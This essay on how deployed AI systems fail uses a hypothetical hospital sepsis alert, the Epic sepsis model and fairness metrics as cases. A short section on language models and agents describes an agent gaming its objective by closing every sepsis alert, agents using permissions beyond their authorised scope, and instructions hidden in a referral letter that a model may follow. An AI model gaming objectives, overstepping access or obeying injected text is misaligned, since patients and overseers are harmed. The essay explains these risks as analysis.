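# Anticipating Failures in Deployed AI Systems: Safety and Robustness Alongside Fairness

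## What does it mean for an AI system to fail?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system fails when, in use, it does not do what the people who depend on it need. A driverless car that does not brake for a pedestrian has failed, and so has a fraud filter that blocks honest customers. The study of such failures is older than AI. Safety engineering began around 1950 in response to the risks of space flight and some military equipment (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025, *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*). Machine learning, which fits a program to examples instead of writing out its rules, has since brought the problem to hospitals, cars and offices.

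Researchers who study fairness ask whether an AI system treats some people or groups worse than others without good reason. Researchers who study safety and robustness ask whether it causes harm and whether it keeps working when conditions change. The answers can differ. For example, a medical alarm that misses half of all sick patients, at the same rate for men and women and for every ethnic group, treats these groups equally but still endangers patients.

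### An invented hospital alert

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. Treatment works best early, because each hour of delay is associated with a 4 percent increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Suppose a hospital runs software to detect sepsis sooner. The hospital, its patients and all their figures are invented, but the software's design resembles that of real products.

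Once an hour, the software collects data on every patient in the emergency department from the electronic health record: age, earlier diagnoses, pulse, temperature, blood pressure, medication, and laboratory results such as lactate, a substance that often builds up in the blood of very ill patients. A model turns these data into a score from 0 to 100, where a higher score means a higher risk of sepsis in the next four hours. A score of 60 or above triggers an alert on a nurse's screen. The nurse checks the patient and, if she suspects sepsis, calls a doctor, who decides whether to order blood cultures and antibiotics.

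In an ordinary week the department sees 1,000 patients, of whom 50 develop sepsis. The alert fires for 120 people. It catches 40 of the 50 sepsis cases, and the other 80 alerts, two in three, are false alarms. The hospital chose the threshold of 60 itself. A lower threshold would catch more cases but also send the nurse to more patients who do not need her.

Sepsis Watch, a program at Duke University Hospital, has much the same structure. Its model also uses the health record every hour to predict sepsis four hours ahead. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* describes how clinicians, administrators and data scientists designed the steps from score to treatment while the model was still in development. They had to decide who should receive the alerts. According to *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, experience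 with an earlier tool suggested that frontline staff already received too many, so the clinical team chose rapid response nurses instead.

### The model and the system around it

The model in the invented hospital is a formula, fitted to the records of past patients, that turns a row of numbers into a score. A data pipeline fetches and formats the numbers. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026) calls the pipeline and model together a machine learning component, and the software product that relies on it the system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws the system's boundary much wider, to include the people who run it, the procedures for approving it and the incentives of the organisation that deploys it. (AUC, the area under the curve, is a common score for how well a model ranks cases.)

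An AI system in this wide sense is a model together with its data feeds, software, users, operators and procedures. This definition is useful for anticipating failures because a model harms people only through the rest of the system. For example, a score that is too low harms a patient only if the patient goes untreated because of it. The danger also depends on the setting, as McDermid, Jia and Habli illustrate with a humanoid robot. In a care home, the robot touches frail people, so its designers must limit its force. In a factory, the best protection may be a way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomy before they approach it.

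Accident investigations can also find causes of failure outside the software. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, and press reports focused on the software's failure to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, revisit the findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board. The operator had been looking at a phone, and managers rarely reviewed operators' conduct afterwards, although they had the means to do so. The Board attributed the crash to an "inadequate safety culture". Better pedestrian detection or regular reviews of operators' conduct might have prevented the death.

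The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, uses "AI safety" more narrowly, to mean only technical solutions, and treats operator training as worthwhile but separate. Researchers also disagree about where to put the remedies. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that most safety questions cannot be answered without specifying a context of use. Their main example is deliberate misuse. A phishing email looks like any other email, so a model that writes emails cannot distinguish the ones that will do harm. They accept exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* counters that some safety measures do belong in the model, and that blanket statements either way do not help.

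The two positions are closer than they seem from their titles. The hospital may well decide that retraining the model is the best remedy for missed cases, but it still has to look at the alert in use to learn whether patients are any safer.

### From fault to harm

The standard vocabulary for failure comes from research on dependable computing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines failure in terms of the service a system delivers, meaning its behaviour as its users perceive it. A *failure* is an event in which that service departs from correct service. An *error* is a wrong condition inside the system that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the cause, or presumed cause, of an error.

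A fault does not always lead to an error or a failure. It can lie dormant for years until some input activates it. An error can disappear before it affects anyone, for instance when new data overwrite a wrong value or a backup takes over. If the error reaches a component's output, the component fails, and its failure becomes a fault for whatever depends on it. Failures can spread this way from one component to the next until they reach a user.

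Safety engineers add one more step before harm, the *hazard*, which is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. In the hospital, the hazard is that a patient has untreated sepsis and nobody is watching them. Harm may not follow, because a doctor passing the bed may notice something is wrong.

Whether a system has failed depends largely on where one draws its boundary. For a company that sells a clinical alert, the service may end when a message appears on a screen, but for the patient it ends when they get antibiotics. If a nurse dismisses a correct alert, the company's product has worked but the hospital's system has failed. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by what a system is for, which a written specification may describe badly. They concede that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable", and that people may recognise one only from its consequences.

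A service can also fail by giving correct output at the wrong time. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports a test of version 1 of a widely used sepsis model, sold by the electronic records company Epic, on 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. The alert fired at some point in 2,253 of the 5,433 visits that involved sepsis, or about 41 percent. When the researchers counted only alerts within a six-hour window, the share fell to 14.7 percent. The median warning time was zero minutes. Epic had by then released a second version with a different design, so these figures do not describe its current product.

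### Three missed patients

A failure can begin in the model. A 74-year-old man arrives at the hypothetical hospital with a spreading infection. His pulse stays at 80 because he takes beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart. The training records included few patients like him, and the fitted formula gives great weight to a fast pulse. His score is only 41, so no alert appears and he gets antibiotics five hours late. The fault is the formula's heavy reliance on pulse, which did no harm until he arrived. The error is the low score, and the failure is the missing alert.

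The data feed can fail while the model works as it did in testing. For example, the laboratory updates its software, and lactate results begin to arrive under a new code. The pipeline does not recognise the code, finds no result and fills in a normal value. A patient whose true score would be 78 gets 52. No error message appears, and the model would pass again if the hospital's data scientists repeated their original test on the stored records.

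In the third case, the computers work correctly. At ten past two in the morning, a patient's score reaches 83 and the alert appears at once. The nurse has answered six sepsis alerts since the evening, four of them false, along with dozens of alarms from monitors and pumps. An ambulance is arriving, so she leaves the alert for later, and the doctor doesn't hear about the patient until five. Kroll and colleagues advise investigators to assume that operators act in good faith on the information they have, which is a reason not to simply blame the nurse. The hospital had also accepted two false alarms in three when it set the threshold.

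Real staff do not pass on every alert either. After two emergency departments introduced a deep-learning sepsis alert, nurses reported notifying a doctor or other provider in about 55 percent of cases, and those patients received antibiotics sooner, according to *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*. In-hospital deaths from sepsis still fell by 1.9 percentage points, though a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the effect of other changes in the same period. In *From AUC to Action*, a letter to an emergency medicine journal, Kshatri (2026) concludes that departments should judge an alert by whether it changes care safely, not only by its AUC.

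### Software without a complete specification

A programmer who writes a payroll program can work from a written rule: above this income, deduct that percentage. A tester can compare each result with the rule. Even then, a program that follows its rule can fail. The software researchers Zave and Jackson, whose scheme *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) adapts to machine learning, express the relation as

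D, S ⊨ R

R is the requirements, what people want to be true in the world. S is the specification, what the machine must do. D is the assumptions about the surroundings. The formula means that if D and S both hold, R must hold too. In the hospital, R is that patients with sepsis get treatment in time. S includes the rule that a score of 60 or more produces an alert. D includes the assumptions that lactate results arrive under a known code and that a nurse is free to respond. When the laboratory changed its code, part of D became false, and R failed even though the software still met S.

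Machine learning weakens S as well. The alert rule is easy to write and test, but nobody can write down which combinations of pulse, lactate and medical history should produce a high score, which is why the hospital needs a learned model. Developers instead supply examples of past patients, each labeled as sepsis or no sepsis. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that the data specify what correct functioning is, and that this specification is always incomplete because no one can collect every possible combination of inputs. For inputs the examples do not cover, such as those of the man on beta-blockers, developers have to assume that similar inputs deserve similar answers. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) also points out that the system can be wrong even when its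 code is technically correct. Engineers fall back on testing because they have no full rule to check against and mathematical proofs do not scale to large neural networks.

Developers also make choices when they define the labels. Duke's developers wrote their own definition of sepsis for Sepsis Watch, while Epic trained the second version of its sepsis model on Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. A patient may meet only one of these definitions, so the same alert can be correct under one and a false alarm under the other.

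### Five properties and their measures

| Property | Meaning | Usual measure | For the invented alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Freedom from unacceptable harm to people, property, society or the environment | Rate of harm in use or, beforehand, the likelihood of an accident times its severity | Patients harmed by late or needless treatment, per 1,000 visits |
| Reliability | How consistently a system performs as required over repeated use under stated conditions | Failure rate, or mean time between failures | Share of hourly runs that finish on time with the right data |
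| Robustness | The degree to which a system keeps performing when inputs or conditions change, by accident or by attack | Loss of accuracy on altered inputs | Cases caught when laboratory results are missing, against cases caught when they are complete |
| Security | Protection against unauthorised disclosure, alteration or withholding of data and services | Share of staged attacks that succeed | Successful attempts to alter a patient's data |
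| Fairness | Absence of unjustified differences in how a system treats people or groups | Gap in error or selection rates between groups | Share of cases caught among women, against the share among men |

Reliability and safety are different properties, though people often confuse them. The Carnegie Mellon textbook chapter *Safety* illustrates the difference with an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a gas tank more reliable because it is less likely to burst, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion is worse. A valve that releases gas early makes even a thin-walled tank safer. Similarly, the hospital could have the alert shut itself off and warn staff whenever laboratory results stop arriving. The alert would then be out of service more often, but patients would probably be safer.

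Robustness has a precise form for a single model:

for all x and x′: d(x, x′) < ε ⇒ f(x) = f(x′)

Here f is the model's decision, d is a measure of the distance between two inputs, and ε is a small number. If two patients differ by less than ε, the model should make the same decision for both. No useful model does this for every pair, since some similar patients always fall on opposite sides of the decision threshold. Deciding which changes should count as small under d is harder, because a model that tolerates a slightly wrong temperature may not tolerate a missing lactate result. Progress has been slow even on well-defined versions of the problem. The National Academies reported that accuracy on RobustBench, a public test of image classifiers under deliberate attack, had not risen much above 70 percent.

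What counts as a failure depends on how safety is defined. The International AI Safety Report defines it mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Dobbe objects that this definition focuses on the model, while safety depends on all the components working together in their environment. He grants that the definition also mentions misuse and costly malfunctions. The sepsis alert supports his objection, because in its worst failures the nurse sees no output at all.

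Avižienis and colleagues do not include fairness in their list of attributes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists it alongside safety, security and reliability in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework now under revision. NIST also cautions that a system with similar predictions across demographic groups is not necessarily fair. For example, people with disabilities may still be unable to use it.

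## In what ways do AI systems fail after release?

Some deployed AI systems attempt a task that no software could perform, and others do well in testing but fail under conditions that the tests left out. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) sorted such failures by cause, partly to object that work on fairness often assumes that systems work. They started with a database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies that journalists had helped compile, and kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the reported harm came from a failure of the technology. They tagged each case with the element that had failed and grouped the tags into four classes.

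| Class | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Predictions with no plausible link to the data, or for which the necessary data do not exist |
| Engineering failures | Poor design, poor implementation, missing safety features |
| Post-deployment failures | Changed conditions, deliberate attacks, uses nobody planned for |
| Communication failures | False claims about a product, or sales for purposes it cannot reliably serve |

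The database includes only failures that reporters noticed, so the taxonomy is a useful guide to how systems can fail but is of little use for estimating how often they do.

### One case from each class

In 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University announced a paper in which they claimed to predict criminality from a person's face "with no racial bias". More data would not have made the method valid. Critics wrote in an open letter that the only plausible link between appearance and crime comes from bias in whom society labels a criminal.

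The case of engineering failure began in 2014, when the BBC uncovered organised cheating in English tests taken by international students in the UK. The testing company, ETS, used voice recognition to look for people who had sat the exam for someone else. It classified 58 percent of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39 percent as questionable, and the Home Office started cancelling visas without an expert opinion on the evidence. Experts later estimated the error rate at between 1 and 30 percent. Of 12,500 people who appealed, 3,600 won, though only some did so by disproving the accusation. Raji and colleagues say they cannot be sure how ETS tuned the model, but they call the case a design failure because nobody had built in protection for people falsely accused.

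Google deployed a language model in its search engine to pick out answers to queries, but the model handled negation badly. A user who asked what to do during a seizure got a list of things *not* to do.

Rekognition, a face recognition product that Amazon sold to police, is an example of how communication failures occur. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran it on members of the US Congress at the default confidence setting, and it matched 28 of them to mugshots. Amazon replied that police should require 95 or 99 percent confidence before accepting a match. But Amazon's promotional material had used 80 or 85 percent, and at least one police client said it had not known it needed to change the default.

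An accident can involve more than one class of failure. In May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature, crashed fatally into a truck in Florida. The software had failed to distinguish the truck's white side from the sky, which is a lack of robustness. Raji and Dobbe recount that US investigators also named the driver's overreliance on automation as a cause, and judged that monitoring his hands on the steering wheel was a poor way to keep him engaged. Tesla could have prevented the death through better vision or better monitoring, and a company that classifies the crash as only one kind of failure may overlook the other remedy.

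### Changed conditions

A developer normally tests a model on cases from the same source as the training data. The test result is a promise about future cases of that kind only. Distribution shift is a difference between those data and the data the model meets in use:

P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y)

Here x stands for the inputs, y for the right answer, and P for how often each combination occurs. The mix of cases may have changed, or the right answer for the same inputs may have changed.

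A change in the mix of patients can make an alert less useful even if the model works exactly as before. In the invented emergency department, 50 of 1,000 weekly patients develop sepsis, and the alert catches 40 of them but also raises 80 false alarms. Suppose a neighbouring hospital opens a unit that takes most of the infected patients, leaving only 10 cases a week. If the alert still catches 80 percent of cases and still fires for about 8.4 percent of the 950 other patients, the nurse sees 8 correct alerts and 80 false ones. The share of alerts that are false has risen from 67 to 91 percent, which gives her good reason to stop paying attention to them.

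In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model before and after COVID-19 arrived. They compared the three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after it. Patient numbers fell by 35 percent, but daily alerts rose by 43 percent, from 953 to 1,363. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained. The researchers did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may well have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average. Even correct alerts could have been of limited use, since many hospitals had built their sepsis procedures around bacterial infections.

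IBM's Watson, which recommended cancer treatments, failed to adapt to the other kind of change, in which the right answer changes. In 2018 a new drug proved highly effective against tumours with a particular genetic mutation. US regulators approved it on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, and doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines. Watson's recommendations did not change, because four cases had almost no effect on a system that learned from large numbers of documents. Unless a person intervenes, a statistical model usually needs many examples to reflect a change that doctors can accept immediately from a small but decisive trial.

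### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Training a neural network usually starts from random numbers, and a different start produces a slightly different model. Developers often treat such models as interchangeable if their test scores match. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed why this is a mistake. They define the expected error of a model f on the training distribution P as

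R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

where ℓ is the penalty for giving the answer f(X) when the right answer is Y, and E is the average over cases drawn from P. Developers look for a model that makes this number small. The process is *underspecified* if many different models make it about equally small. The test cannot separate them, so the developers receive an arbitrary one, and these models may behave very differently on cases that do not come from P.

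Two sepsis models might rank past patients equally well even though one relies on the lactate value and the other on the hour a doctor ordered the test. The hour is informative because doctors order tests at night mainly for patients who worry them. If the hospital then starts testing everyone at night, only the model that relies on timing will go wrong.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers with identical code and data, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random start. On the standard test, the models averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The drop in the average is ordinary distribution shift, but the spread, about twenty times wider than on the standard test, is the sign of underspecification.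 A model's standard score barely predicted its score on the pixelated images. A larger classifier, trained on far more data, averaged 55.5 percent on the pixelated images, but its spread there was still about nine times its spread on the standard test.

The same pattern appeared in medicine. Ten models for detecting eye disease that again differed only in their random seed varied more in accuracy on images from a type of camera absent from their training data. In another experiment, 15 models used the hospital records of 703,782 US veterans to predict acute kidney injury. When the researchers shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that doctors do not need for the diagnosis, the models performed worse, and their scores, which had been nearly the same, varied more. Two models that differed only in their seed changed their decisions mostly for different patients.

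The kidney experiment shows how a failure could happen, but it doesn't document any harm to patients. Time of day and accompanying tests carry some real medical information, and the records had random noise added for privacy. The paper probably understates the problem in one respect, because its experiments mostly varied the random seed, while real developers make many other arbitrary choices.

Underspecification differs from a defect in the training data and needs a different remedy. In one well-known case, a skin cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious spots. The ink did predict cancer in the training pictures, so any model that did as well as possible on them would have used it, and the developers needed other pictures. When a process is underspecified, a good model already exists among those that score equally well, and developers need an extra requirement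 to select it. In a preliminary test on the kidney data, a model trained without the time of day scored just as well on the standard test.

### Bad records and feedback loops

In 2011 Idaho set out to calculate limits on Medicaid assistance for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities. The developers discarded two thirds of the historical records because of entry errors and values that made no sense, then fitted a formula to the rest. Some recipients lost much of their support. Officials first refused to explain the calculation, calling it a trade secret. The public learned of the flaws only after a court ordered disclosure. The staff who reviewed appeals believed they had neither the authority nor the expertise to overrule the result.

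Bad data can also enter at any later date, as when a laboratory code changed without warning in the hypothetical hospital. Monitoring the share of missing or default values for sudden changes would reveal many such faults.

A feedback loop arises when a system's output influences the data that people later use to train or judge it. Predictive policing is prone to this because police records show where officers found crime, and there is no complete record of where crime occurred. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but officers spend 60 percent of their time in the first. About 60 percent of the crimes they record will be in that district. A model that assigns patrols in proportion to recorded crime will then recommend the same split, and each new month of data will appear to confirm it. If the model instead sends all patrols to the district with more recorded crime, the other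 district will soon appear to have none.

Feedback loops in hospitals can be harder to spot. A sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and many definitions of sepsis count those orders as evidence of infection. The alert can then look correct partly because of the orders it prompted, or look wrong because early treatment stopped the patient from ever meeting the definition.

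### Attacks and unplanned uses

An adversarial input is one designed to make a model fail. People have fooled face recognition with printed three-dimensional masks and software-generated make-up patterns. Much of the research concerns tiny changes to digital images, which critics say real attackers rarely use. That objection is fair for a company deciding what to test first, since attackers normally choose the easiest method that works.

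Users can cause the same kind of failure without meaning to. Face recognition depends heavily on the quality of the picture an officer submits. In one year the Las Vegas police used pictures classed as "non-suitable" in almost half of their searches, and other departments have submitted sketches, or photographs of celebrities who resembled a suspect. Raji and colleagues hold designers partly responsible, who could have the software warn the officer or reject the picture. Testing the software on good photographs would not have revealed this problem.

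### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented failure of a deployed medical model involves several of these causes. Epic built the first version of its sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. It released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

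Researchers at the University of Michigan then checked the model against their own records, in a study published in June 2021. The study covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, and the model produced a new score every 15 minutes. Its AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold studied, the model flagged 18 percent of all hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67 percent. These figures imply that only about one in eight flagged hospitalisations involved sepsis. To measure how much the model added to doctors' own judgment, the researchers counted the sepsis patients it flagged who had not received antibiotics in time. There were 183, or 7 percent of all patients with sepsis.

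This study's abstract reports "poor discrimination" only in the statistical sense, meaning that the model's scores do a poor job of separating patients with sepsis from those without it. Raji and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the model discriminated against under-represented groups, but a model's scores can be equally poor for every group.

Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the Michigan team said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to show when sepsis began. Definitions cannot explain the whole gap, though. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies and found 0.65, with very large differences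 between sites. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a score that rises after the order may look accurate in an evaluation without giving the doctor any new information.

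In 2022, Epic released a redesigned sepsis model that addressed the earlier criticisms of method and that hospitals can adjust to their own records. The company told Becker's Hospital Review that the Sepsis-3 definition had not existed when it developed the first model (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. It scored patients live while the old version ran silently alongside it.

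| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC per encounter, lowest and highest site | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged encounters with sepsis, when the threshold catches 60 percent of cases | 7 to 14 percent | 13 to 26 percent |

The new version was better at every site and showed no major differences in performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those that followed the underlying rate of sepsis. It is still demanding to use. To catch 60 percent of cases, one site needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37, so a hospital that copies another hospital's threshold could get a very different alert. Staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within 12 hours.

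The study also documents an ordinary commercial failure. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour of a visit if no blood count is available yet, because those scores vary too much. At the University of Michigan, 30 percent of encounters with sepsis met its definition within that first hour, before a blood count was available, so the model gave no usable warning for them. At the other three sites, the share was between 10 and 20 percent. This happened without a software crash or misuse, and a headline AUC that leaves these patients out does not reflect it.

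A feedback loop may have inflated the paper's results, because live alerts could have prompted the cultures and antibiotics that define a sepsis case. According to the paper, the effect was probably small, since sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels and every site had already been using alerts from the old version. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new model, while more than 100 organisations still ran the original, four years after the Michigan study.

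### Language models and agents

Language models and agents can fail in more ways than a sepsis model, which can only get a number wrong, because a language model writes text and an agent acts on it.

Language models fabricate information because they produce text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, with no separate step to check whether the result is true. It often is, because much of the training text was true. Suppose the hospital uses a model to summarise patient histories, and one record doesn't mention allergies. Most summaries in the training data do mention them, so the model may write that the patient is allergic to penicillin, in the same assured tone as the rest. A sepsis score of 55 at least looks uncertain, but a reader can't tell from the summary that the allergy was invented.

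Attackers can also hide instructions in the material a language model is given to work on. The model receives its orders and this material as one stream of text, and nothing in that format guarantees that it will treat the material only as information. If a referral letter contains an instruction addressed to the hospital's software, the model may follow it. Writing this kind of adversarial input requires no mathematics and no access to the hospital's computers. If the model is an agent that can send messages or change records, the attack can affect anything its account can access.

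Gaming happens when a system satisfies the objective as stated but defeats its purpose. An agent told to reduce the number of open sepsis alerts could close them all. In terms of Zave and Jackson's formula, the agent would meet the specification S but not the requirement R that patients get treatment. Written objectives nearly always leave such gaps, and a more capable agent will find more of them.

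Agents also take actions outside their authorised scope. A hospital may want an agent only to book appointments but, for convenience, give it an account that can also cancel operations. The agent can then do more than anyone has approved. A human clerk would usually recognise the limit, but developers have to state it for an agent or, better, enforce it through the account's permissions. Long tasks add to the risk. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and errors are independent and never corrected, it completes a 100-step task without error only 37 percent of the time.

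An AI agent can be competent and still fail. A hospital's booking agent might find the right record, fill in every field correctly and cancel an operation that nobody wanted cancelled. This possibility complicates the argument Raji and colleagues made in 2022, that the fear of losing control of an intelligent agent is "extremely premature" because a system must work before it can work too well.

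## Can a fair system still be unsafe?

A system can treat every group alike and still be dangerous, because the standard measures of fairness only compare groups with one another. Raji and colleagues mention a face recognition pilot run by New York's transit authority that had a reported error rate of 100 percent. An error rate of 100 percent is the same for every group, so comparing error rates between groups would have found no problem.

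### What the formulas compare

Write Ŷ for a system's decision, Y for the truth and A for the group a person belongs to. In the invented hospital, Ŷ = 1 means that the alert fires, Y = 1 means that the patient has sepsis, and A is 0 or 1 for two groups of patients. *Demographic parity* requires the alert to fire for the same share of each group:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Pr stands for probability, and the bar means "among people for whom".

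Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, repeat two objections to this criterion from earlier work. An alert could pick out the sick patients in one group and healthy patients in the other, and it would pass as long as the shares matched. A perfect alert, on the other hand, would fail if sepsis were more common in one group, because it would rightly fire more often there. They propose *equalised odds* instead, which compares only patients whose true condition is the same:

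Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

The alert must catch the same share of septic patients (y = 1) in both groups and raise false alarms for the same share of patients without sepsis (y = 0). A perfect alert meets both conditions. A weaker criterion, *equal opportunity*, keeps only the condition for y = 1. It therefore requires equal miss rates, since the share of cases an alert misses is one minus the share it catches.

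These formulas require two rates to be equal but don't set how high the rates should be. Hardt and colleagues point out that a system can satisfy equalised odds by giving everyone the same answer. An alert that never fires would pass, even though it misses every case in both groups. Their method instead searches among the systems that meet the criterion for the one with the lowest expected loss. This search makes the result useful, but an auditor who checks only the criterion can't tell whether anyone carried it out.

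Safety engineers look at expected harm, which is the probability of each outcome times its severity, added up over all outcomes:

H = Σᵢ pᵢsᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome i and sᵢ is its severity. Groups do not appear in this formula at all. Robustness does involve a comparison, but between conditions:

ΔR = R_changed(f) − R_original(f)

R is again the expected error of a model f, and ΔR is its expected error on changed inputs minus that on the original ones. A robust model has a small ΔR. Equal rates between groups do not guarantee a low H or a small ΔR.

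### Three sepsis alerts

The hypothetical emergency department sees 50 patients with sepsis a week, or 200 in four weeks. Suppose 100 belong to each of two groups, and the hospital is choosing between three alerts. All three raise false alarms at the same rate in both groups, so we need to compare only the cases they miss. Suppose also that one in ten patients whose sepsis the alert misses will die but would have lived with prompt treatment.

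| | Missed in group 1 | Missed in group 2 | Total missed | Expected avoidable deaths | Equal miss rates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 40 | 40 | 80 | 8 | Yes |
| System B | 5 | 15 | 20 | 2 | No |
| System C, at first | 8 | 8 | 16 | 1.6 | Yes |
| System C, after a laboratory change | 50 | 50 | 100 | 10 | Yes |

Under System A, a septic patient has a 0.4 probability of being missed and, if missed, a 0.1 probability of an avoidable death. The expected harm is 0.04 avoidable deaths per septic patient, or 8 among 200. Only System A passes the equal-miss-rate test, but System B would save six more lives. Even group 2, which does worse than group 1 under System B, has 25 fewer missed cases than under System A. A hospital that required equal miss rates would therefore buy System A, even though it is worse for both groups.

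How unequal System B looks depends on which rate the hospital compares. Its miss rate is three times as high in group 2 (15 percent) as in group 1 (5 percent). The difference sounds much less alarming when the hospital compares the cases it catches, because the 85 percent caught in group 2 is almost nine tenths of the 95 percent caught in group 1. The gap is a good reason to look for a fault that developers could fix, but not a reason to prefer System A.

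System C, which was built for lactate in milligrams per decilitre, does well until the laboratory starts sending millimoles per litre, which makes every number about nine times smaller. A patient with a dangerous value of 36 now appears in the data with a 4, which would be very low in the old units. The alert's miss rate rises from 8 to 50 percent in both groups. A weekly fairness report that shows only the gap between groups would show zero both before and after the change.

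These invented figures show only that a system can have equal error rates, low harm or robustness without having all three. They don't show how often this happens in real products.

### Fairness work that assumes a working product

Raji and colleagues use the term "functionality assumption" for the habit of taking for granted that AI systems work. Technical work on fairness, for example, often tries to balance fairness against accuracy, as if the model would be the best available, or at least useful, without the fairness requirement. One early method changed a model's scores to remove differences between groups while preserving the order of the candidates, which makes sense only if that order was right to begin with.

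A system can seriously harm people even when no one alleges discrimination. Michigan's MIDAS system wrongly flagged more than 20,000 cases as unemployment benefit fraud. One of the people it accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. He would have suffered the same harm even if the system had made false accusations at the same rate in every ethnic group.

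Hiring software is the main example of a fairness test replacing a test of whether the product works. According to Raji and colleagues, audits of hiring tools mostly check the four-fifths rule and rarely mention validation, evidence that the tool predicts who will do the job well. The rule comes from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) explains that it requires the selection rate of each race, sex or ethnic group to be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. If a tool selects half of the men who apply, it must select at least 40 percent of the women. Demographic parity is stricter and requires equal rates.

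A lottery would normally pass this audit. If an employer drew names at random from a large pool of applicants, every group would be selected at about the same rate, but the selections would be unrelated to job performance. A company could sell this lottery as an AI hiring tool and truthfully advertise that it had passed a bias audit.

The US federal guidelines on employee selection, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), encourage employers to use valid procedures but do not require a validity study where there is no adverse impact, meaning no substantial disadvantage for a protected group. Raji and colleagues point out that disparate impact law requires a tool to be adequately predictive. Under the guidelines, however, an employer needs to provide evidence of this only after a disparity appears, and selecting applicants by lottery may never create one.

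On October 16, 2026, the EEOC sent the White House a final rule that would rescind the guidelines' interpretive portions, according to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). The guidelines stay in place until the rule takes effect. After that, employers could still face disparate impact claims under the Civil Rights Act, but they would lose the main federal guidance on how to validate a test.

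Raji and colleagues cite earlier studies to support their claim about audits, but they do not count how many audits omit validation. They also acknowledge exceptions, such as the US Food and Drug Administration's guidelines for AI in medical software, which strongly emphasize performance. The functionality assumption is therefore common in some fields, but not everyone who works on fairness makes it.

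### Fairness beyond equal rates

A defender of fairness research could object that the three alerts expose a weakness of parity tests, and that fairness is a much broader idea. This objection has considerable merit. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) shows that several common criteria, including demographic parity and equalised odds, are special cases of a more general theory of equality of opportunity. Anyone who chooses one of these criteria also makes moral assumptions that do not appear in its formula.

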